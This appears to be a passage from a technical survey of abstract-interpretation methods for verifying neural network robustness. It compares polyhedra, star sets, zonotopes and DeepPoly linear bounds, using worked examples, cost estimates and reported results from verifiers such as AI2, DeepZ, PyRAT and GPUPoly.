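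Listing vertices instead would not help, because this polyhedron has about 7 × 10¹⁸ of them. Affine maps are exact in the polyhedra domain, as Gehr and colleagues state, but here the exact result is too large for any computer to store.

An analyser could postpone the problem by keeping the pixels as variables. The same set then needs only 168 inequalities for the pixels and 20 equations for the neurons. But the first unstable ReLU requires a hull over all 104 variables, and computing that hull requires projection. The analyser could avoid projection by adding the triangle constraints for each unstable neuron to a linear program. This prevents the exponential growth, but it is a single-neuron relaxation because it gives up the hull of the whole shape.

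Each unstable neuron also requires a hull. If half the neurons in a layer of 1,000 are unstable, the analyser must compute 500 hulls, each on the result of the one before. Singh and colleagues write in their 2025 monograph that polyhedra and octagons are not well suited to network verification because networks have many nonlinear assignments and typically no loops. The nonlinear assignments explain the number of hulls. The size of each hull depends on how many variables are related, and dense layers differ most from programs in this respect.

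Analysing a program also requires convex hulls wherever two branches meet, but if the variables fall into blocks of ten, a box over one block has only 1,024 vertices. A dense layer puts all its neurons in one block, so the analyser cannot split a hull over 1,000 neurons into smaller ones without losing precision.

### The polyhedra runs in AI2

Gehr and colleagues tried the polyhedra domain on real networks in 2018. Their analyzer, AI2, can use any domain in the Apron library, including polyhedra, but they left polyhedra out of their results because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks. The smallest architecture they list has 60 neurons in three layers of 20. Their server had two Intel Xeon processors and 512 GB of memory.

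On the same set of MNIST networks, which went up to nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 took less than ten seconds on average to check a property with zonotopes, a relational domain that requires less computation. If "several days" means three, polyhedra took at least 25,000 times as long on a network with one-thirtieth as many neurons as the largest of these.

This is weak evidence for a general claim, since the paper devotes one sentence to it and doesn't report exact times or how many pixels could vary in those runs. The perturbations brighten only pixels that are already close to white. With the smallest bound, 0.001, a pixel can change only if it is within 0.001 of full brightness. A run with 84 pixels that could vary would have had too many constraints after the first layer to finish in days, so the runs that did finish presumably had far fewer such pixels.

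A different library might also have been faster, because Apron does not split variables into blocks. But splitting would help little on a dense network. Even the elevenfold speedup that ELINA achieved on net_ppp would only reduce three days to about six and a half hours, still very slow for a 60-neuron network. Later verifiers have mostly used hulls for small groups of neurons instead of whole layers.

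The size of the numbers is another difficulty. Polyhedra libraries usually compute with exact fractions because rounding could make a result unsound. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the numbers in program analyses usually fit into machine integers, although hulls occasionally produced very large ones. In a network, a 32-bit floating-point weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, so a product of three weights from successive layers can have 72, more than a 64-bit integer can hold. The library then has to use slower arithmetic for large numbers. Program constraints also tend to contain few variables, so the library can store only the nonzero coefficients, but in a dense layer almost all coefficients are nonzero.

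### Networks with few inputs

Some networks have so few inputs that exact analysis is practical. The best-known examples are the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, so a box over the inputs has only 32 vertices. The networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

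Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of phases can occur. In the first layer, the inputs at which a given neuron switches phase form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a line. Fifty hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so at most that many of the 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of 50 neurons' phases can occur. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations can occur. Later layers divide the regions further, but properties often concern a small part of the input space, where many neurons are stable.

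Taking the convex hull can lose this advantage because the hull can have more dimensions than the input. For a single input x in [−1, 1], the pair (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) traces two line segments that meet at a corner. The segments are one-dimensional, like the input, but their hull is a two-dimensional triangle. Similarly, the hull of the possible outputs of a 50-neuron layer can have up to 50 dimensions, even if the network has only five inputs.

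**Star sets**, which Tran and colleagues applied to networks in 2019, avoid hulls by keeping every piece separate. A star set describes a shape as an affine function of parameters subject to linear constraints. An affine layer changes only the function, so applying it takes little computation and requires no projection. At an unstable ReLU, the analyser makes two copies of the star, adds one constraint to each, and sets the neuron to 0 in the copy where its input is negative.

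On the example network, the two ReLUs in the first layer divide the input square along its diagonals into four triangles. In the second layer, x7 is never negative, and x8 takes both signs only in the triangle where x3 and x4 are both non-negative. In that triangle x8 equals 2·x2, so the triangle splits in two and the analysis ends with five stars. The network is linear on each star, and together the stars give the exact range [1, 3] for x11 − x12.

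The polyhedra domain describes the same result with one triangle. Keeping the pieces separate loses no precision, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ stars, so the number of shapes now grows exponentially instead of the size of one shape.

**Hybrid zonotopes** describe all the pieces in a single expression. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map. A hybrid zonotope also has linear equations and binary variables that are either −1 or 1. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable, which selects the phase, and a fixed number of continuous variables and equations. The description is exact, and its size grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons. The example network needs three binary variables.

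Checking a property on this description requires determining whether any setting of the binary variables allows a violation. There are 2ᵏ settings for k variables, so solvers for mixed-integer programs have the same worst case as a direct search over phases.

Gehr and colleagues measured how an exact method scales by comparing AI2 with Reluplex, a solver from 2017 that splits neurons into phases only when it has to. Reluplex usually took a few minutes on networks with up to 600 neurons, but often reached the limit of one hour per property on larger ones. It proved 3 of 60 properties on a network with 1,200 neurons and none on one with 1,800, while AI2, using up to 64 zonotopes at a time, proved 57 on the first network and 45 on the second. Without the time limit, Reluplex often took more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had proved. Later exact solvers are much faster, so these results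 do not show how large a network exact methods can handle now.

### Tropical polyhedra

Another approach is to use shapes that fit ReLU better than convex ones do. **Tropical polyhedra** come from an algebra in which maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. In this algebra max(0, x) is a linear expression, so a tropical polyhedron can represent the bent graph of a ReLU exactly, without taking a convex hull or splitting into cases. Goubault and colleagues used them to analyse ReLU networks in 2021.

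The affine maps become the difficult part. Adding a constant to a variable is linear in tropical algebra, but adding two variables is not, because ordinary addition is tropical multiplication. The analyser therefore has to approximate the weighted sums, which ordinary polyhedra represent exactly and which make up most of the computation in a dense layer.

Tropical polyhedra lose the relation between x5 and x6 in the example network. If a tropical polyhedron contains two points, it also contains the point formed by taking the larger value of each coordinate. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so any tropical polyhedron that encloses the possible values of (x5, x6) must also contain (2, 2). The upper bound on x7 is then 4, the same as with boxes. With a negated copy of each variable, as Miné uses for octagons, tropical polyhedra can express x5 + x6 ≤ 2, but not a general weighted sum of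 several hundred neurons.

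## Zonotopes

With zonotopes, unlike tropical polyhedra, weighted sums are exact and the analyser has to approximate ReLU. This suits dense layers better.

### Noise symbols

Since a **zonotope** is the image of a box under an affine map, the analyser can store the map itself instead of the constraints or vertices of the shape. It writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of **noise symbols**, which are variables that range over [−1, 1]:

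xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁·ε₁ + αᵢ₂·ε₂ + … + αᵢₘ·εₘ

The zonotope contains every point obtained by giving each symbol a value in [−1, 1]. To find a neuron's range, the analyser adds up the absolute values of its coefficients. If the sum is r, the range is [βᵢ − r, βᵢ + r], and the neuron reaches both ends. An input that ranges over [l, u] has centre (l + u)/2 and its own symbol, with coefficient (u − l)/2.

A zonotope records dependence between neurons by letting them share symbols. In the example network, the inputs are x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂, so the first two neurons are x3 = ε₁ + ε₂ and x4 = ε₁ − ε₂, each of which lies in [−2, 2]. Their sum is 2·ε₁, because ε₂ cancels, so it also lies in [−2, 2]. A box analysis adds the two ranges and gets [−4, 4]. The zonotope analysis would give the same loose range if x4 had two symbols of its own, because nothing would cancel. The pairs (x3, x4) fill exactly the diamond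 that the polyhedra domain found.

### Affine layers are exact

Write a layer's inputs as x = β + A·ε, where β holds the centres and the matrix A holds the coefficients, with one row for each neuron and one column for each symbol. The layer computes

W·x + b = (W·β + b) + (W·A)·ε

The right-hand side is again a centre plus weighted noise symbols. Each choice of values for the symbols gives the same point on both sides, so the new zonotope contains exactly the points the layer can produce. Computing it takes one matrix product, W·A, and a small update of the centres. For n neurons, d inputs and m symbols, the product takes n·d·m multiplications, even if the weights connect each neuron to only a few inputs.

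When 84 pixels feed 20 neurons, the resulting polyhedron has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ constraints. This polyhedron is a zonotope, so 20 centres and a 20 × 84 matrix of coefficients (1,680 in total) describe the same set.

The short description limits zonotopes to a much smaller family of shapes. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so neither a triangle nor half of a diamond is a zonotope. An analyser that intersects a zonotope with an inequality therefore usually has to enclose the result in a new, larger zonotope, and ReLU causes the same problem.

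### The rule for an unstable ReLU

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, introduced the rule that most later zonotope verifiers use for unstable neurons. The paper's verifier, DeepZ, dates from 2018, a year before DeepPoly.

Suppose x lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and y = max(0, x). The rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ, because a zonotope can describe such a band with one extra symbol. For λ between 0 and 1, the difference max(0, x) − λx is 0 at x = 0 and grows in both directions, reaching −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u. The lines y = λx and y = λx + h therefore enclose the graph if h is the larger of these two values.

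The lines and the limits on x form a parallelogram with area h·(u − l). A steeper slope increases −λl and decreases (1 − λ)u, so h is smallest where the two are equal. This gives

- λ = u/(u − l)
- h = −ul/(u − l)

With μ = h/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)), the new expression is

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new

where ε_new is a symbol that no other neuron has used. The rule is sound because, whatever values the old symbols take, the true output exceeds λx by some amount between 0 and h, and some value of ε_new produces that amount. Each unstable neuron needs its own new symbol. If two neurons shared one, the zonotope would contain only outputs for which both errors were equal, and it would leave out values that can occur.

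The area of the parallelogram is −ul, twice the area of the triangle relaxation. For l = −2 and u = 2, the areas are 4 for the parallelogram, 2 for the triangle and 8 for the box. The parallelogram and the triangle have the same upper side. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x bound the triangle from below, while only y ≥ λx bounds the parallelogram. The parallelogram therefore allows y = −1 at x = −2, although a ReLU output is never negative.

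Singh and colleagues prove that this choice has the smallest area of all zonotope approximations that change only the expression for y. They consider minimising the volume of the whole zonotope too computationally demanding, and it would also stop the analyser from treating neurons one at a time. Their rule takes time proportional to the number of symbols.

The same idea works for the sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, with the slope set to the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. These functions are not linear on any interval, so every neuron adds a symbol unless its input is constant. To remain sound despite floating-point rounding, DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds its ends outward.

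### The earlier method of splitting and joining

AI2 handles ReLU with zonotopes as it does with polyhedra, by splitting the shape at zero and joining the two parts, but with zonotopes both steps usually need an approximation.

Gehr and colleagues work through a case with two neurons, a = 0.5·ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5·ε₃ and b = 2 + 0.5·ε₁ + 0.5·ε₃. The range of a is [−2, 2]. For the part where a ≥ 0, AI2 narrows the range of ε₂ to [0, 1]. This zonotope contains the required half of the shape, but also some points where a is negative, as low as −1. For the part where a is negative, a becomes 0, which leaves a line segment. The segment happens to lie inside the first zonotope, so the join returns that zonotope unchanged.

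The older method, AI2, gives a smaller zonotope than DeepZ here. AI2's zonotope has area 4 and DeepZ's has area 5, while the true set after the ReLU has area 3. DeepZ's rule minimises the area in the plane of one neuron's input and output, which does not guarantee the smallest area in the plane of two neurons.

The join is harder when neither part contains the other. Two zonotopes generally have no single smallest zonotope that contains both, and an approximate join can change the expression of every neuron in the layer. DeepZ changes only the expression of the neuron it is processing. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons and found AI2 much slower and much less precise. DeepZ matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds for each neuron, and was up to 2.5 times as fast.

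### The example network with zonotopes

In the first layer of the example network, both unstable neurons have the input range [−2, 2], so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The ReLUs add the symbols ε₃ and ε₄. The table shows the results of applying the DeepZ rule to the whole network.

| Variable | Expression | Zonotope range | Box range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | ε₁ + ε₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
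| x4 | ε₁ − ε₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄ + 0.375ε₅ | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄ + 0.5ε₆ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
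| x11 − x12 | 2.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄ + 0.375ε₅ | [0.25, 4] | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The zonotope's upper bound on x7 is 3, compared with 4 for the box and a true maximum of 2. It improves on the box because ε₂ cancels when the analyser adds x5 and x6. The remaining error comes from ε₃ and ε₄, which represent the ReLU errors. They are independent in the zonotope, so both errors can be at their maximum together.

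The zonotope gives x7 a looser lower bound than the box does. It allows −1, although the true value is never negative. The analyser therefore treats the neuron that computes x9 as unstable, although it is stable, and approximates it with λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375.

The analysis still proves the property, because it computes a lower bound of 0.25 for x11 − x12. The true minimum is 1, so the analysis has lost three quarters of the margin after two layers. As with the other domains, subtracting the separate ranges of x11 and x12, here [−0.25, 5.5] and [−1, 2], would not prove the property, because it gives a lower bound of −2.25.

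Neither domain is better on every variable. Computing the box range of [1, 5] for the difference also requires cancelling x10 first. That range has a tighter lower bound than the zonotope's but a looser upper bound.

### The growing number of symbols

Affine layers add no symbols, but each unstable ReLU adds one, which stays until the end of the analysis. The matrix therefore gains columns at every layer.

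Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and half the neurons in each layer are unstable. The analysis starts with 1,000 symbols and ends with 6,000, so the last matrix has 6 million coefficients. If the analyser treats every matrix as dense, the matrix product takes 1 billion multiplications in the first layer and 5.5 billion in the tenth. The total is 32.5 billion, about 1,600 times as many as in a box analysis. A single octagon closure over 2,000 variables takes about twice that many updates.

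The total number of multiplications grows faster than the depth. Twenty such layers take 115 billion, about three and a half times as many as ten. If all neurons were stable, twenty layers would take only twice as many as ten.

DeepZ takes longer when more neurons are unstable, and larger changes to the input make more neurons unstable. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, its average running time was 5 seconds when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 7 seconds for changes of up to 0.2, and 17 seconds for 0.3. The share of images DeepZ could verify fell from 97% to 79% and then to 37%.

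### Merging symbols

An analyser can limit the number of columns by merging symbols. A simple way is to choose a group of symbols and replace their terms in each neuron's expression with one new symbol, used only for that neuron. The new symbol's coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients it replaces. Every neuron keeps the same range, and the new zonotope contains the old one, so the step is sound.

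Merging loses the dependence that the old symbols recorded. In the example network, x7 contains 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ and x8 contains 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄. Merging ε₃ and ε₄ into one new symbol in each expression gives x7 = 1 + ε₁ + η₁ and x8 = ε₂ + η₂. The ranges of x7 and x8 stay the same, but the range of x7 + x8 grows from [−2, 4] to [−3, 5] because ε₄ no longer cancels.

In this small case, two new symbols replace two old ones, so merging does not reduce their number. With 6,000 symbols and 1,000 neurons, merging 5,000 of the symbols leaves 2,000. Merging all 6,000 leaves one symbol for each neuron, which is a box. The method thus allows a range of compromises between zonotopes and boxes, and the loss of precision depends on which symbols the analyser merges. Symbols with small coefficients are the natural ones to merge, although many small terms can add up to a large error.

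*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a verifier that merges symbols to keep their number below a limit set by the user. PyRAT offers several merging heuristics and settings, which users can adjust for each network. The paper states that merging keeps the analysis correct but loses some precision, and it doesn't report how much.

### Results from 2018

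AI2 made the first large comparison of boxes and zonotopes on neural networks. It tested 60 robustness properties, covering ten images and six sizes of brightening, on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. Boxes proved 11 of the properties and zonotopes proved 43. Boxes proved none once pixels could brighten by more than 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half at every size. On a network of the same shape for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes proved 35.

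AI2 can also keep several zonotopes at once instead of immediately joining the two parts of a ReLU. When the number of zonotopes exceeds a limit, it joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. With up to 64 zonotopes, it proved 45 properties on the MNIST network, only two more than with one. Most of the improvement over boxes came from the shared noise symbols rather than from keeping cases separate.

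These networks were trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to make them robust or easy to verify. DeepZ's best-known result is instead for a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons trained with DiffAI, a method that computes bounds with abstract domains during training and adjusts the weights to tighten them. On this network, DeepZ verified 97% of the first 100 MNIST test images when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

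The result shows that zonotopes can handle a network of this size, but not that they are precise on every such network. Training made a large difference in AI2's experiments as well. Gehr and colleagues measured how far they could move an image in the direction of an attack before verification failed. The average was 0.026 for a network with ordinary training and 0.209 for the same architecture trained against projected gradient descent attacks. Colour images were harder for DeepZ. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, also trained with DiffAI, it verified 50% of images for pixel changes of up to 0.006.

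### Zonotopes in current verifiers

Researchers still use DeepZ's rule, often as one component of a larger method. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) use it in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, which studies whether a verifier can save time by reusing intermediate results from earlier proofs. They ran 750,000 queries on each network, based on ten images, to check robustness against changes to any three pixels. Each query allowed a larger group of pixels to vary, so one proof covered many groups of three. The table gives the share of queries that each domain proved on some of their CIFAR-10 networks.

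| Training | Zonotopes | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| Against projected gradient descent | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| CURE, for robustness to several kinds of change | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Certified patch defence, convolutional network | 85.3% | 96.8% |

Zonotopes proved about four times as many queries as boxes on the first two networks, but boxes did better on the last. The patch defence computes interval bounds during training, which probably makes its networks especially suitable for box analysis. The zonotope rule also allows negative ReLU outputs, which boxes never do. The two domains may not have received identical queries, because the query generator splits a group of pixels into smaller groups after a failed proof.

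The extra precision required little extra time. On the network trained against projected gradient descent, zonotopes took 5,227 seconds for all the queries, or about 7 milliseconds per query on a graphics processor, while boxes took 4,298 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds per query. These queries leave most pixels fixed, so the analysis starts with relatively few symbols.

PyRAT runs the box and zonotope domains together and intersects their bounds. The box bounds on a ReLU's output are exact whenever the bounds on its input are. On the example network, intersecting the box range [0, 4] for x7 with the zonotope range [−1, 3] gives [0, 3], which makes the neuron that computes x9 stable. If the analyser also cancels x10 before computing the final bounds, the difference x9 + 1 lies in [1, 4], with the lower bound from the box and the upper from the zonotope.

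PyRAT can also recover the triangle relaxation by adding constraints to the noise symbols. A **constrained zonotope** has the same expressions as an ordinary one, but its symbols must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. The analyser must then find ranges by minimising each expression subject to the constraints, instead of adding up absolute values.

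For this step, Lemesle and colleagues multiply each constraint by a non-negative number, subtract the results from the expression, and minimise what remains over the box of symbols. The minimisation again requires only a sum of absolute values, so they avoid using an exact solver. Any choice of multipliers gives a sound lower bound, so PyRAT can improve them step by step and stop at any time. For x7 in the example network, multipliers of 1 on x5 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ 0 leave x7 − x5 − x6, which is always 0. The lower bound on x7 is therefore 0 instead of −1.

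PyRAT also supports hybrid zonotopes, the exact form with binary variables, but so far only for small networks. When a single analysis fails to prove a property, PyRAT splits the inputs or the phases of unstable neurons into cases and analyses each one. It came third in the field's annual competition in 2023 and second in 2024, but these results reflect the whole tool, including its search for counterexamples, rather than zonotopes alone. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds for each neuron.

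### Affine images of ellipsoids

Keeping the affine map instead of enclosing its result also helps when the inputs do not form a box. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider inputs in a Euclidean ball, where the sum of the squared pixel changes is limited. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for an MNIST image.

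Before each layer's ReLUs, they intersect three shapes: a box, an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and the image of an ellipsoid under the layer's affine map. This image is another ellipsoid, usually tilted. Like a zonotope, it keeps the dependence between neurons that the weights create. Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used only the box and the untilted ellipsoid, whose intersection can be far too wide in directions where the true set is narrow.

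Chiu and colleagues use this set to find better linear bounds on the ReLUs, then substitute those bounds backwards through the network. DeepZ instead carries a zonotope forward to the output. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, the method verified 90.5% of images, compared with 33% for SDP-CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the share verified rose from 34.5% to 51.5%, while the average time rose from about 7 to 21 seconds. In these experiments they used the tilted ellipsoid only at the first layer. An appendix extends the bounds to affine images of boxes, which are zonotopes, but the reported experiments all use Euclidean balls.

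## Linear bounds for each neuron

A zonotope relates neurons to one another through shared noise symbols. DeepPoly, a verifier Singh and colleagues published in 2019, instead relates each neuron directly to the neurons before it by storing one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. To find a neuron's numeric range, it substitutes these bounds backwards through the network until only the inputs remain.

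### The DeepPoly domain

For each variable xᵢ, the analyser stores

- a linear expression Lᵢ in earlier variables, with xᵢ ≥ Lᵢ
- a linear expression Uᵢ in earlier variables, with xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ
- two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ

A network with n variables therefore has exactly 2n linear inequalities, whereas a general polyhedron over the same variables can need exponentially many.

For an affine neuron, both expressions are the weighted sum itself, so the domain represents affine layers exactly. For a ReLU, both expressions contain only the neuron's input. The description takes little more memory than the network's weights. Every bound stays valid throughout the analysis because the network assigns each variable only once.

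The interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] must contain every value that the two linear bounds allow. The analyser can therefore handle a ReLU in constant time, using only the two endpoints stored for its input.

### One lower bound instead of two

The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has one upper bound, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps the upper bound and one of the lower bounds. Either choice gives a triangle larger than the original, with area u(u − l)/2 for y ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for y ≥ x. Singh and colleagues choose the smaller area, so they use y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

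For l = −1 and u = 3, the rule gives y ≥ x, and the area is 2 instead of the 6 that y ≥ 0 would give. The triangle relaxation has area 1.5, and DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3. DeepPoly's area is never larger than the parallelogram's, because it equals the smaller of −l and u multiplied by their average, while the parallelogram's equals the smaller multiplied by the larger. The two areas are equal when −l = u.

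Choosing y ≥ x allows y = −1 in this example, although a ReLU output is never negative. The analyser must then store −1 as the neuron's lower bound to keep the interval consistent with the linear bounds.

Keeping both lower bounds would avoid this, but the number of bounds would grow exponentially during substitution. In the example network, x7 = x5 + x6. The analyser can combine the bounds x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≥ x3 with x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4 in four ways, which gives the lower bounds 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4 on x7. Together these four are exact, because x7 always equals the largest of them. But a sum with p positive terms has 2^p combinations for its lower bound, and a sum with q negative terms has 2^q for its upper bound. A neuron with positive weights on 500 unstable ReLUs would have about 3 × 10^150 lower bounds. A linear program like Ehlers's avoids this growth, but the analyser then has to run a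 solver for each bound. With a single lower bound for each neuron, substitution always produces a single expression.

### Back-substitution

To find the numeric lower bound of a neuron, the analyser takes these steps:

1. Start with the neuron's linear lower bound.
2. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient with its linear lower bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its linear upper bound.
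3. Collect terms, so that each variable appears only once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only network inputs remain. Then insert the smallest value of each input with a positive coefficient and the largest value of each input with a negative one.

For the numeric upper bound, it starts with the linear upper bound and makes the opposite choice in every replacement.

Each replacement is sound because it can only lower the expression or leave it unchanged. If w is positive, w·x is at least w times any lower bound on x, and if w is negative, w·x is at least w times any upper bound on x. The final value is therefore a valid lower bound. Most of the precision comes from step 3, where terms that reached the expression by different routes can cancel.

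A linear-programming solver can also compute such a bound from the two linear inequalities for each neuron. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, back-substitution finds the same bound as the solver, and much faster.

### The example network with linear bounds

Both ReLUs in the first layer have the input range [−2, 2], so the two possible lower bounds give equal areas. Singh and colleagues use y ≥ 0 in this case, and the upper bound is y ≤ 0.5x + 1. The upper bound on x7 then follows from two rounds of substitution:

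- x7 ≤ x5 + x6
- x7 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2
- x7 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, x7 is at most 3. x5 and x6 are both at least 0, so x7 lies in [0, 3]. Substituting the ranges of x5 and x6 into the first line instead would give [0, 4], as the box analysis does.

The second line also gives a bound of 4, because x3 and x4 are both at most 2. The bound improves only in the last step, where x2 cancels.

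| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | DeepPoly range | Zonotope range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
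| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | [1, 4] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 3] |

Unlike the zonotope analysis, DeepPoly finds that x7 is never negative, so it handles the neuron that computes x9 exactly.

### Bounding the difference as a new variable

The last row of the table needs its own variable because subtracting the separate ranges of x11 and x12 again gives a lower bound of −1. Subtracting their linear bounds in terms of the inputs also gives −1. Back-substitution gives x11 ≥ 1 and x12 ≤ 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5, so the difference is at least −0.5 − 0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2, which is −1 when both inputs are 1. The analyser has already replaced x10 with 0 in the bound on x11 and with its upper bound in the bound on x12, so the x10 terms can no longer cancel.

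Singh and colleagues instead add the variable x13 = x11 − x12 as if the network had one more affine layer. The first substitution gives

x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1

and x10 disappears before the analyser has replaced it with anything looser. Since x9 = x7 and x7 lies between 0 and x1 + 2, the difference lies in [1, 4]. The lower bound equals the true minimum.

For a classifier with ten classes, the analyser adds nine such variables, one for each wrong class. This takes little extra work, because the analyser already runs back-substitution for every hidden neuron.

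### The cost of back-substitution

In a network of depth L whose inputs and layers all have width n, the analyser holds one coefficient for each neuron of the layer it has reached during back-substitution. At a ReLU layer, it changes each coefficient separately, which takes about n operations. At an affine layer, it multiplies the n coefficients by the n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. Bounding a single neuron therefore takes up to n²L multiplications, and since the network has nL neurons, the whole analysis takes O(n³L²). Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) derive the same growth rate in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

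In a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, a neuron in the first layer needs no substitution through an affine layer, one in the second layer needs one, and one in the tenth needs nine. Across the ten layers, that makes 45 steps. Each step takes a billion multiplications for a layer's 1,000 lower bounds and another billion for its 1,000 upper bounds. The total is 90 billion multiplications, less than one and a half times the work of a single octagon closure over 2,000 variables.

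The zonotope analysis took 32.5 billion multiplications on the same network with half of the neurons unstable. At twenty layers, the totals are 380 billion for back-substitution and 115 billion for zonotopes. The back-substitution total, like the zonotope total, grows roughly with the square of the depth, because each layer must be substituted back through more layers than the one before.

### Stopping early

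To save work, Singh and colleagues suggest substituting all the way back for only some neurons, or stopping at an earlier layer and inserting the ranges already stored there. If the analyser substitutes back through at most three affine layers for each neuron, the ten-layer network takes 48 billion multiplications instead of 90 billion. The twenty-layer network takes 108 billion instead of 380 billion, because the work now grows in proportion to the depth rather than its square.

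The loss of precision depends on how the network was trained. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, measured it with Neuton, a compiler that turns a short description of a verifier into code for whole layers. DeepPoly generally became more precise with every extra layer of substitution on networks with ordinary training. On networks trained against projected gradient descent attacks, however, its precision improved only over the first few layers, and further substitution just took more time.

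They also tested other ways to reduce the work, using 32 networks. One variant saves expressions from earlier back-substitutions and reuses them at later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the networks, but its average precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly and 23% for boxes. Another variant, SkipPoly, writes bounds in terms of neurons two layers back instead of one. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16 of them.

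Substituting back through more layers does not always tighten a bound. If a ReLU has the input range [−1, 3], substituting y ≥ x gives a lower bound of −1, even though a ReLU's output is always at least 0. Müller and colleagues therefore compute a candidate bound at every layer on the way back and keep the tightest.

### Back-substitution on graphics processors

The analyser can perform back-substitution for all neurons in a layer at the same time, because each neuron needs only the bounds of earlier layers. It puts their coefficients into one matrix, with a row for each neuron, and multiplies that matrix by the weight matrix of the layer it has reached. Graphics processors (GPUs) are very fast at matrix multiplication.

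GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' verifier, runs DeepPoly's analysis on a GPU. A dense layer needs only an ordinary matrix product, but in convolutional networks most of the coefficients are zero. In their example, the expression for a neuron covers a 3 × 3 window of the previous layer and a 4 × 4 window of the layer before that. GPUPoly computes these windows in advance and packs the coefficients inside them into small dense matrices. Müller and colleagues report that implementations using standard matrix routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

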